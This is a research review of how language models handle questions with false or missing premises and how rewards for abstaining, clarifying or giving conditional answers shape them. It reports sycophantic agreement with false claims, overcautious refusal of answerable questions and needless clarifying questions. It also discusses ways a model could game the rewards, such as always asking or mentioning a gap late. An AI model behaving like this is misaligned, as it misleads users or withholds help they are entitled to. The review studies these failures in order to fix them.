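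Reasoning also made models less likely to give a neutral reply, which was the right response to claims with mixed evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on those claims fell from 18.5% to 5.0%. This suggests that reasoning may also hurt how models handle presuppositions that they should neither endorse nor reject because their truth is unknown, such as the presupposition that the survey's sample was random.

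Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which models supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning before agreeing with the user. The researchers suggest that models respond as if users want agreement, which would fit the pragmatic explanation. They add that training models to give a single final answer may push them toward a confident conclusion.

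Wang and colleagues found that reasoning made the checking step stricter. Without outside evidence, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 22% of the true presuppositions in Cancer-Myth when it used reasoning, down from 33%. On Syn-QA², the share fell only from 74% to 72%.

### Checking only the suspicious questions

When the evidence is easy to check, a model can correct false premises while rarely rejecting true ones. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) tested models in conversations about images, where a model can check a premise by looking at the picture. The models differed widely in how often they corrected false premises, but on average they wrongly corrected true ones only about 1% of the time, so the models that corrected more false premises were not simply objecting to everything.

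For questions without a picture, Wagner tried using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it finishes reading a question. Wagner trained the probe to recognize questions with false presuppositions, and added an instruction to look for errors only to the questions it flagged. Llama then challenged 42% of false presuppositions and 14% of sound questions. Adding the instruction to the same number of randomly chosen questions gave 26% and 20%, so the probe selects questions better than chance, although it misses many errors.

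At the 13% rate from WildChat, 130 of every 1,000 questions would contain a false presupposition. If told to check every question, Llama would challenge about 96 of those 130 and 496 sound questions. With the probe, it would challenge about 55 of the 130 and 122 sound questions. About seven in ten of its challenges would still be mistaken, so a model that only suspects a presupposition is false will often do better to answer and state the assumption than to tell the user it is false.

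## Training models to respond to a missing premise

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems with known answers and reward a reply when its final answer is correct, so a model gains nothing by pointing out that a question is incomplete. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give a short proof about tests that also applies to rewards. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and requests for more information. A guess with any chance of being right then scores more than 0 on average, so guessing is always a better policy than abstaining.

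This kind of scoring can make an improvement look like a setback. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Abstaining cut wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. On accuracy alone, the version that didn't abstain looks better, even though it made about three times as many errors.

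The usual remedy is to penalize errors. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining scores 0, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when the penalty is small and abstain when it is large.

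Penalizing wrong answers helps less with hidden assumptions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that their definition of an error doesn't fit questions whose right answer depends on context outside the prompt. Suppose the answer key for the two-child problem is 1/3, and a model assigns 90% probability to that answer because the puzzle was in its training data. Even with a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, replying only "1/3" scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average. A reply that gives 1/3 for one process and 1/2 for the other doesn't match the key, so it scores zero at best. The model can predict the key without any information about how anyone learned about Mr. Smith's son. A developer has to change what counts as correct to reward the better reply.

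### Rewarding "I don't know"

The simplest change is to reward the model for replying "I don't know" to an incomplete question. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to alter competition mathematics problems so that they no longer had an answer, for example by deleting a condition or making it vague. The altered problems replaced 10% of the training problems. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an unaltered problem or "I don't know" to an altered one, and 0 for any other reply.

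The table compares this mixture with ordinary training on complete problems only. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and AMC 2023 is a set of 40 competition problems.

| Model | "I don't know" to altered problems: ordinary → mixture | GSM8K accuracy: ordinary → mixture | AMC 2023 accuracy: ordinary → mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
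| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models quickly learned to give the new reply but became somewhat worse at ordinary mathematics. The smallest model learned almost nothing. Part of the decline in mathematics may come from faulty training data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that only 87% were correct. If an altered problem still has an answer, a model earns more reward for refusing it than for solving it.

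The larger models also refused far more unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 9% to 99%. But all the answerable questions in the study's tests were mathematical, so the results don't show whether the model would also refuse factual questions that have answers.

A model that replies "I don't know" can also discard a useful answer. In one of the study's examples, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, the rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The original problem specified that the integers start at 1, which makes the answer 7. Without that condition, a conventionally trained model assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37. The model trained on the mixture replied "I don't know", on the grounds that infinitely many combinations would fit.

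Only four do. For the average to have a denominator of 17, the number of remaining integers must be a multiple of 17, and the integers must all be positive.

| Integers on the board | Number erased |
|---|---|
| 1 to 69 | 7 |
| 10 to 61 | 40 |
| 18 to 52 | 21 |
| 27 to 44 | 37 |

A reply with these four cases would have been far more informative to the user, but it would have received a reward of 0. The false claim about infinitely many combinations also could not affect the reward, which depended only on the final phrase.

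### Removing one condition from a solved problem

*Ask, Condition or Abstain*, from August 2026, uses a reward that distinguishes among the useful replies. Its method, ACA-RL, makes incomplete questions from solved ones. In one example, a contest has ten problems, and a correct answer earns 5 points while an incorrect one loses 2. Olivia answered every problem and scored 29, and the question asks how many she got right. The answer is 7, because 7 × 5 − 3 × 2 = 29.

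1. A language model separates the problem into its background, its conditions and its question. It then writes out the solution as a graph, in which arrows show which conditions each step depends on.
2. The program picks a condition that the solution needs and damages it in a randomly chosen way. It might delete a number, remove a relationship, or replace a qualifier with an irrelevant one. Here it deletes the 5 and the 2.
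3. A model rewrites the result as a natural question. The new version mentions only that correct answers add points and incorrect ones subtract them.
4. A filter discards the question if the original reasoning was faulty or the new version still has a definite answer.
5. The program stores the new question with a note of what is missing.

The graph matters because many facts in a word problem don't affect the answer, and deleting one of those leaves the question answerable. The filter catches most of the remaining failures. Experts labeled 556 candidate questions, and the filter correctly classified 93.0% of them as answerable or unanswerable. Of the questions it passed, 94.4% were unanswerable. If the same rate held for all 120,000 training questions, more than 6,000 of them would still have an answer.

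During reinforcement learning, a model judge sorts each reply to an incomplete question into one of five classes. The example replies here are illustrations.

| Class | Example | Reward in training | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "How many points does a correct answer earn, and how many does an incorrect one lose?" | 1.0 | 100 |
| Conditional answer | "(29 + 10w) / (r + w), if a correct answer earns r points and an incorrect one loses w" | 0.6 | 75 |
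| Abstention | "There isn't enough information to say." | 0.3 | 50 |
| Explicit assumption | "7, assuming 5 points for a correct answer and a loss of 2 for an incorrect one" | −0.3 | 25 |
| Plain answer | "7" | −1.0 | 0 |

About 30% of the training questions were incomplete. The researchers compared ACA-RL with training on complete problems only and with training that rewarded "I don't know". They tested all three methods on ordinary math problems and on a benchmark of 274 incomplete questions that human experts had checked.

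| Model | Training | Incomplete questions (score) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Complete problems only | 8.7 | 93.9% | 93.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% | 92.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | ACA-RL | 51.7 | 91.5% | 92.6% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Complete problems only | 5.3 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | "I don't know" | 49.4 | 89.7% | 91.2% | 67.3% |
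| Qwen3-14B | ACA-RL | 57.2 | 90.6% | 92.8% | 69.6% |

Rewarding correct answers on complete problems alone made the models much worse on the incomplete questions, as expected from the argument about guessing. Before reinforcement learning, the 8B and 14B models had scored 22.8 and 29.2 on those questions.

ACA-RL lowered scores only slightly on the two competition sets, MATH-500 and AIME. On the easier GSM8K problems, it lowered them by 2.4 points for the 8B model and 4.2 for the 14B model, less than "I don't know" training did. The drop may be larger on GSM8K because everyday word problems rely on more unstated conventions, which a model trained to detect gaps may start to treat as missing premises.

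Early in training, the models learned to abstain. Conditional answers and clarifying questions became common more slowly and gradually replaced some of the abstentions. This order makes sense because the same abstention works for any incomplete question, while a conditional answer or a good clarifying question has to fit the particular gap. A developer who stops training early, or tracks only how often the model avoids a definite answer, could end up with a model that has learned only to abstain.

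### What the ACA-RL reward favors

Abstaining on every question would score 50 on the benchmark, barely less than the 51.7 that the 8B model scored with ACA-RL. The average also doesn't show how the model responded. A model would score about 51.7 if it abstained on 96.5% of the questions and asked about the rest, or if it asked about 51.7% and made up answers to the others. The 14B model's 57.2 is better evidence of something beyond abstention, but the share of replies in each class would be more informative than either average.

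The same five classes determine both the reward and the benchmark score, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. They also tried a simpler measure on two other sets of unanswerable problems, using a prompt that allowed "I don't know" and giving credit only for declining to answer. The model trained to say "I don't know" scored higher than ACA-RL on both sets, 95.2% to 91.3% on one and 91.2% to 84.9% on the other. Each method did best on the measure closest to its own reward. Human experts agreed with the judge on 95% to 98% of sampled replies, so the judge seems to sort replies reliably, but how many points each class deserves is open to doubt.

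The benchmark's results for different kinds of damage may also be unreliable. GPT-5's overall score is 20.1, but none of its scores for the six kinds is above 11.5, which is impossible if the overall score is an average of them. The earlier finding that disrupted qualifiers are harder to notice than missing numbers is based on those figures.

The penalty for explicit assumptions suits Olivia's contest, where nothing in the question points to 5 and 2 rather than 10 and 1, but it works poorly for the two-child problem. "1/3, assuming someone asked Mr. Smith whether he has a boy" would lose 0.3, while "There isn't enough information to say" would gain 0.3, although the first reply gives a correct result and the condition under which it holds. A model trained this way on probability puzzles would learn to withhold answers that users could have checked.

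A clarifying question earns a higher reward than a conditional answer, whatever the user needs. If asked what a jacket costs at 20% off, a model that maximized this reward would ask for the original price rather than reply "80% of the original price". The researchers write that their reward model also accounts for whether a reply identifies the missing premise, but the reward in their formula depends only on the reply's class. "Could you tell me more?" might therefore earn the full point unless the judge compares the question with the stored note.

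### Keeping complete questions in the mixture

A model trained only on incomplete questions could earn the maximum reward by asking for more information every time. Adding complete questions to the training set prevents this, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how many are needed. Suppose the model answers 90% of complete questions correctly when it tries. A correct answer to a complete question earns 1, and any other reply earns 0. On an incomplete question, asking for the missing information earns 1 and a plain answer loses 1.

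If 30% of the questions are incomplete, a model that always asks scores 0.30 on average, and one that always answers scores 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.33. A model that can tell complete questions from incomplete ones scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.93.

| Share incomplete | Always ask | Always answer | Tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
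| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

If 10% of the training questions are missing a premise, a model that always answers already gets most of the available reward, so learning to tell the questions apart would add little. If 50% are, always asking earns much more reward than always answering, and a model that is still bad at telling the questions apart may learn to ask every time.

The researchers found a similar pattern in short ACA-RL training runs. When 10% of the training questions were incomplete, the model scored 28.3 on the benchmark and 92.5% on GSM8K. With 30%, it scored 43.8 and 90.1%. With 50%, it scored 53.2, but its GSM8K accuracy fell to 82.1% and its AIME accuracy was more than 10 points lower than with the 10% mixture. They chose 30% as a compromise. The best percentage for another model will depend on the rewards and on how accurate the model already is.

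### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Gu and colleagues, who measured how often models notice missing information but answer anyway, also designed a training method to prevent this, called Judge-Then-Solve. The model must first list what the question provides, check whether that is enough, and write either "ANSWERABLE" or "UNANSWERABLE". If it writes "UNANSWERABLE", it must stop reasoning and abstain.

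The researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 1,100 examples of this format. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for following the format, giving a final reply that agreed with its verdict, and reaching the right outcome. The model lost a point if it abstained on a complete question. The table also includes results from ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the outcome, on the same kind of questions, and from prompting the untrained model to check for missing information first.

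| Model | Method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Answered complete questions | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Outcome reward | 64.7% | 52.7% | 99.4% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% | 86.8% |
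| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Outcome reward | 69.4% | 63.6% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 93.4% |

After Judge-Then-Solve, nearly every model reply that noticed a gap also abstained. The format nearly guarantees this, because "UNANSWERABLE" has to come immediately before the final reply, so the overall abstention rate is the better measure of success. DeepSeek's rate rose far above the rate it reached with the outcome reward. Qwen's improved less, and the model still missed about 27% of the gaps. The drawback was that the models refused to answer 5% to 8% of complete questions.

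The 14% figure quoted earlier may overstate how often Qwen identified a missing premise but answered anyway after training with the outcome reward. It comes from the paper's text, but the results in the table above give about 6%.

The prompt did about as well as training with the outcome reward, which suggests that the untrained models could often find the gap if told to look. The ACA-RL results also suggest this. With the ordinary prompt, the model trained only on complete questions scored 8.8 out of 100 on one set of unanswerable problems. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", it declined to answer 74% of them. But the wording of the prompt matters. In the same study, a prompt asking the model to express its uncertainty led to a score of only 9.6 on the main benchmark.

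One example from Gu and colleagues is a question about the probability that three points are all closer to one another than the radius of a circle, with no process given for choosing the points. The original model and the one trained on outcomes treated this as a standard contest problem and calculated an answer. The model trained with Judge-Then-Solve abstained and raised the questions of whether the points were uniformly random and whether they lay on the circle itself. This is encouraging because the training questions were mostly mathematical word problems with missing facts, but it is only one example.

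A better reply would have added that the probability is 1/12 if someone picks three points independently and uniformly on the circle. All three distances are then less than the radius exactly when the points fit within a sixth of the circumference, which has probability 3 × (1/6)². But the training discourages such a reply, because the judge's instructions for incomplete questions count "a number or formula with variables" as a failure to abstain. In another example, Jenny gives away 1/3 and 1/4 of a pizza and eats two slices, and the question is how many are left. The model gets the reward for answering "I cannot answer this question" but not for answering "Five-twelfths of the slices, minus two."

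### Rewarding models that stop once they notice

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (September 2026) took a different approach to the same failure in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They found that reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, even though the first quarter of the reasoning was enough to identify what was missing. The models could use much of the rest to fill the gap, for instance by picking a common figure for the unstated number of students on a campus and calculating with it.

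Their reward penalizes reasoning that continues after the model first mentions the gap. If the reasoning has n sentences and the gap first appears in sentence k, then

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the outcome is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n.

Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10 and eventually abstains. Its reward is about 0.92 if it stops after 12 sentences and 0.63 if it stops after 40. A model that reasons for 40 sentences and then gives an unsupported answer gets 0.13. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers found that training mainly shortened the reasoning.

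They compared this reward with one for correct outcomes only and one that also penalized total length. The figures are averages over four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Reward | Tokens of reasoning, unanswerable questions | Tokens of reasoning, answerable questions | Change in accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,261 | 1,055 | |
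| Correct outcome only | 1,170 | 1,068 | −2 points |
| Correct outcome, with a penalty for length | 243 | 275 | −9 points |
| Correct outcome, with a penalty for reasoning after the gap | 591 | 689 | −3 points |

All three rewards made the models abstain more often when they should, so part of the improvement comes from training on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, whether or not brevity is rewarded. The clearest advantage of Tsvilodub and colleagues' reward is that it cut reasoning length by 44% without the accuracy loss that came with a general length penalty. The prompt always warned the models that information might be missing, so the results may not hold when users give no such warning.

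When a question has a hidden assumption, stopping early can be a mistake. A model that notices the missing process in the two-child problem still has to calculate both answers, 1/3 and 1/2. If it notices the gap in sentence 10 and calculates for ten more sentences, it would lose a quarter of a point under this reward, and Judge-Then-Solve would not allow those sentences at all. A developer who wants conditional answers could penalize only the sentences that invent a value for the missing premise and then rely on it, though a judge would find those harder to identify.

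### A proposed recipe for probability questions

The following recipe adapts these methods to unstated generating processes. It is a proposal, and none of the studies above has tested it.

A training example can start with a puzzle that states in a separate sentence how the information was obtained. For example, a bag holds three cards: one red on both sides, one blue on both sides, and one red on one side and blue on the other. Ann draws a card at random. *She tosses a coin to choose a side and tells Ben its color.* Ben learns that the card has a red side. How likely is it that both sides are red? Ann always reports red if she drew the card with two red sides, and does so half the time if she drew the mixed card, so the answer is 2/3.

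The next step is to write a second complete version with a different process, such as *Ben asks whether the card has a red side, and Ann truthfully says yes.* Both cards now always lead to the report, so the answer is 1/2. Deleting the italicized sentence from either version leaves the same incomplete question.

The label for the incomplete question is the full set of processes and answers, where an ordinary dataset would have a single number:

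| Version | Label |
|---|---|
| Ann reports a side chosen by coin toss | 2/3 |
| Ann answers Ben's question | 1/2 |
| Process deleted | 2/3 for a randomly chosen side; 1/2 for a yes to Ben's question; in general 1/(1 + r), where r is the chance that the mixed card leads to the report |

A program can calculate these answers with the Bayes procedure from earlier, which makes the filter more reliable than asking a model to judge. If every plausible process gives the same answer, the shortened question is complete and belongs among the controls. For example, Ben might learn only that both sides are the same color. The two single-colored cards are equally likely to produce that report whether he asked or Ann volunteered it, so the chance that the card is red is 1/2 in both cases.

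Keeping both complete versions prevents a model from doing well by always giving the same reply. Suppose the three versions appear equally often, a correct reply gets a reward of 1, and listing both cases gets nothing when the question states the process. A model that always answers 2/3, always answers 1/2, or always lists both cases is then right on only one version in three. Only a model that reads how Ben found out can get the full reward.

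The reward for the incomplete version should depend on the content of the reply. A reply that gives the answer for each process would earn full credit. So would asking how Ben learned of the red side, if the user is there to reply. One correct answer that names its process would earn partial credit, unlike in ACA-RL. "It depends" would earn very little, and a number alone would earn nothing. As discussed earlier, the setting determines which of the better replies should earn the most.

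Some cues could let a model detect a missing premise without understanding the question. The incomplete version of a puzzle is one sentence shorter, so a model might learn that short puzzles lack something. Adding a harmless sentence to some incomplete versions, such as "Ben writes down his guess", removes that cue. The complete and incomplete questions should also cover the same subjects, since the model that saw only flawed questions about cancer learned to challenge every question about cancer.

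A small set of written examples could teach the format before reinforcement learning, but it shouldn't be the only training. After fine-tuning on such examples alone, Gu and colleagues' Qwen model answered only 77% of complete questions. Reinforcement learning brought that back up to 96%.

The final test should use kinds of puzzle the model never saw in training. If it trained on puzzles about cards and children, the test could use puzzles about game shows, random chords and captured tanks. In a tank puzzle, the deleted sentence might be "every tank was equally likely to be captured". A model that succeeds only on new card puzzles has probably learned to recognize card puzzles rather than to notice a missing premise.

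## Training models to ask useful clarifying questions

Human raters label many of the preference pairs that developers train models on, and they usually see only the conversation so far and the two possible replies. This puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because a question helps only after the user responds, and the raters never see that response. An immediate answer looks complete even if it rests on a guess about what the user meant. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggested in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why models of the time so often answered without asking.

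The rewards for incomplete math problems have a similar limit, since they score a clarifying question without checking what it leads to.

### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang and colleagues labeled each possible response only after simulating the conversation that followed it. They used search-engine questions for which annotators had given several correct answers, and simulated a separate user who wanted each answer. For every candidate clarifying question, one model wrote each user's reply, and another model then answered the original question. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. A direct answer's score was the share of users who wanted that answer, and ties went to the direct answer.

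Suppose four people pose the two-child question. Two of them asked Mr. Smith whether he has a boy, so their answer is 1/3. The other two heard about a child picked at random, so theirs is 1/2.

| Reply | Users who end up with the right answer |
|---|---|
| "1/3" | 2 of 4 |
| "Can you give more context?" (the users repeat the puzzle, and the model answers 1/3) | 2 of 4 |
| "Did you ask whether he has a boy, or hear about one child picked at random?" | 4 of 4 |

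The specific question scores higher than the direct answer, but the vague one only ties with it, which counts as a loss. If all four people had asked Mr. Smith, even the specific question would only tie, so the rule also discourages needless questions. A conditional answer would serve all four people, but it would get no credit because this scoring compares a single short answer with the expected one.

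Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Compared with labels based on a single turn, the new labels improved the match between the models' answers and the users' expected answers by 4–5%. They also improved decisions about when to ask by 3%. In the tests, GPT-4 simulated the users and refused to respond to any question that didn't address the ambiguity, and each refusal counted as a failure.

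### How CIGAsk scores a question

A label based on the final answer shows whether a conversation succeeded, but not how much a particular question contributed. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure that contribution directly. Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning in conversations with a simulated user, and the model may ask up to three questions before it answers. The reward has three parts:

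reward = F1 of the final answer + 0.3 × gain from each question + bonus for deciding correctly whether to ask.

F1 combines precision and coverage as before, but applies them to the words of the answer. The gain compares two versions of the conversation that differ only in whether they include the user's reply:

gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

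A frozen reference model, which training never changes, supplies both probabilities.

Suppose the user heard about a randomly picked child, so the correct answer to the two-child question is 1/2. Without the reply, the frozen model gives that answer a probability of 20%. A question that brings out how the user learned about the boy might raise it to 80%. The gain is then log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, which adds 0.42 to the reward. If "Can you give more context?" only leads the user to repeat the puzzle, the probability barely moves and the gain is close to zero. CIGAsk limits each gain to between −0.5 and 2, so one question can add at most 0.6. (Training later rescales the gains and the other rewards separately, which changes their relative size.)

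The gain can't teach a model to ask if it never does, so the bonus rewards the decision itself:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Question labeled ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Question labeled clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus is unequal because not asking about a clear question earns no bonus. Asking therefore raises the bonus by 0.6 if the question is ambiguous and lowers it by 0.3 if it is clear. Counting only the bonus, a model should ask whenever it thinks the chance of ambiguity is above one in three. If not asking about a clear question also earned 0.3, the threshold would be one in two.

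### What the gain and the bonus each contribute

Li and colleagues tested CIGAsk mainly on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and the text around them. A typical ambiguous question asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" when the table covers both 2018 and 2019. All results here are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
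| Prompt to answer at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Final answer and gain | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Final answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk (all three) | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
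| CIGAsk, with the model in training computing the gain | 0.607 | 23% | 10% |

The bonus mostly determines how often the model asks, while the gain mainly makes its questions more useful. In conversations where the model asked something, F1 was 0.768 with all three rewards and 0.700 without the gain. Without the bonus, the model's questions failed about twice as often. The model often answered its own question before the user could, or restated the request instead of asking anything.

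The smaller differences in F1 are weak evidence, because each result comes from a single training run. Lowering the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 gave an F1 of 0.702, which is lower than with no bonus. The changes in how often the model asked are much larger, so they are easier to trust.

The model with an F1 of 0.795 also asked many unnecessary questions. About 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous. In 1,000 questions with that mix, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. A different base model trained with the same rewards, Gemma 2 9B, avoided most of these. It asked for clarification on 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones, with an F1 of 0.774.

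The training also depends on a cooperative simulated user. GPT-4o played this role, with access to the intended question and instructions to give only the detail the model asked for and to push back on vague questions. In one test, "Could you provide more context?" got only a restatement of the request, while "Which period are you asking about?" got the year and led to the right answer. A real person might have mentioned the year in response to either question, so the simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of specific questions.

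Unreliable replies from the simulated user reduce performance more. When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, simulated the user, F1 fell to 0.677 and the trained model asked for clarification on only 46% of ambiguous questions. In a manual check of eight cases, the small model's reply matched the intention the user was supposed to have only once. The larger Qwen2.5-7B matched it in all eight, and training with that model gave an F1 of 0.783.

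The bonus requires a label of ambiguous or clear for every training question. For puzzles made by deleting the sentence that states the process, the program that deletes it can also label each version. For ordinary user requests, annotators must supply the labels, and they can overlook a hidden assumption as easily as anyone else.

### Rewarding the question without its result

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) took a simpler approach, rewarding the form and quality of a question rather than the outcome of the conversation. The model earned a point for marking its reasoning and its question in the required format. A judge model added a score for qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. The training data were roughly 25,000 synthetic conversations about booking trains, hotels and restaurants, each with an ambiguity that the model had to resolve by asking.

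After SpeakRL training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 46.2% of tasks in simulated conversations, up from 25.6%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Fine-tuning on example conversations reached only 28.8%. Training on preference pairs reached 45.7%, too close to SpeakRL's result to tell which method works better. Each pair contrasted a conversation in which the model asked a question and succeeded with one in which it didn't ask and failed, so these labels also depended on how the conversations turned out.

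Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize unnecessary questions. A model could earn nearly the full reward by asking a well-phrased question every time, and the training data has no examples where it should answer without asking, because every conversation needed clarification. The shorter conversations suggest that the model didn't ask every time in the tests. But Claude Sonnet 4 generated the training data, judged the questions and played the user, so the model may have learned to ask questions that suit that particular user.

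Another possible reward depends on whether the reply to a clarifying question changes the model's answer. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) used this for questions about images, such as whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year, which can depend on the hemisphere. A clarifying question earned 0.5 if the reply changed the answer and lost 0.3 if it didn't. Other parts of the reward discouraged repeating the user's words and encouraged clarifying questions like those people had written.

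This is easier to compute than CIGAsk's gain, but it penalizes some useful questions. Suppose a model would answer 1/3 to the two-child question by default. If the user confirms that someone asked Mr. Smith about boys, the answer stays the same and the model loses 0.3, even though it now has a reason for its answer. CIGAsk would reward the question if the reply made 1/3 more probable. The simpler rule would also give the model 0.5 for a question whose reply turned a right answer into a wrong one.

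### Learning how many questions to ask

A model sometimes needs to ask more than one clarifying question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested this in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, using shopping conversations in which a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The model was given a list of the items the customer could mean. It could ask up to three questions about features such as brand, price or position, and then had to name the item. It gained 1 point for the right item, lost 1 for a wrong one, and lost 0.1 for each question. A question was therefore worth asking if it raised the chance of naming the right item by more than 5 percentage points.

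Without training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct asked a question in 51.9% of the conversations that needed none, and asked nothing in 73.9% of those that did need one. Its prompt described it only as a shopping assistant and didn't tell it to identify an item. Most of its questions were offers to add something to the cart or to help in another way, so the 51.9% reflects ordinary sales talk more than excessive clarification. It named the right item 78.2% of the time, slightly less often than when told to answer immediately (79.2%).

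The researchers calculated how many questions each conversation needed by repeatedly choosing the feature that best narrowed the list. The last three columns show how often a model asked exactly that many questions and then named the right item.

| Training | Average reward | One question needed | Two needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.486 | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Imitating the calculated questions | 0.938 | 98% | 86% | 48% |
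| GRPO | 0.926 | 99% | 66% | 25% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 98% | 62% | 20% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 98% | 85% | 56% |

The last three methods use reinforcement learning and start from the imitating model. GRPO compares several complete conversations about the same request and reinforces the better ones. It gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a redundant question gets as much as a useful one. ArCHer also learns to estimate the value of each turn, but it too often stopped a question early. BACE, which Khebour and Krishnaswamy designed, leaves the model that writes the questions unchanged and trains only a small component that tracks which items remain possible and chooses between asking and answering.

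BACE's advantage over imitation is small. Only 48 conversations needed three or more questions, so the gap between 56% and 48% is four conversations. Imitation did so well partly because its training examples included the best action at every step. Developers can calculate that action only if they know which item the customer means.

The test also made it easy to decide whether to ask. When the customer's meaning was clear, the list contained only one item, so a model could learn to ask whenever it saw more than one. All the trained models did this almost perfectly. The two-child question doesn't come with a list of possible processes, and the scripted customers in this test always answered accurately.

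### Noticing a gap, asking for the right fact and using it

A model can detect that a problem is missing information without being able to identify what to ask for. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested whether models could pick the right question from a list when a problem lacked exactly one fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model must work out how many are left. The right question is how many she started with.

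The best models picked the right question more than 80% of the time in school math problems, but only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning problems. They often failed even on problems they could solve when given the missing fact. In the logic problems, the useful fact may be several steps from the conclusion, so a model has to work backward through the rules to find it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

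More recent models still have trouble when several facts are missing. Huang and colleagues asked models how many additional facts they would need to solve logic problems. The models almost never labeled an incomplete problem as complete, but they tended to underestimate how much was missing. When two facts were missing, their estimates were too low about four times as often as too high.

Telling the models how many facts to ask for improved their choices only a little. In longer conversations, they often stopped before they had enough information. In most models, conversations with a poor first question but a good second one ended with enough information nearly as often as those with a good first question.

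A model can obtain a missing fact and still answer incorrectly. *MIRA-Math* (Al Bateh and Saab, 2026) gave models 2,310 math problems that each lacked one fact and let them ask for it in their own words. Another model held the fact and supplied it only if the request was specific enough, so "Can you help me solve the recurrence?" got nothing. The table separates failures to obtain the fact from failures to solve the problem after obtaining it.

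| Model | Never got the missing fact | Got it but answered wrongly | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 18.7% | 7.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 68.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 23.1% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
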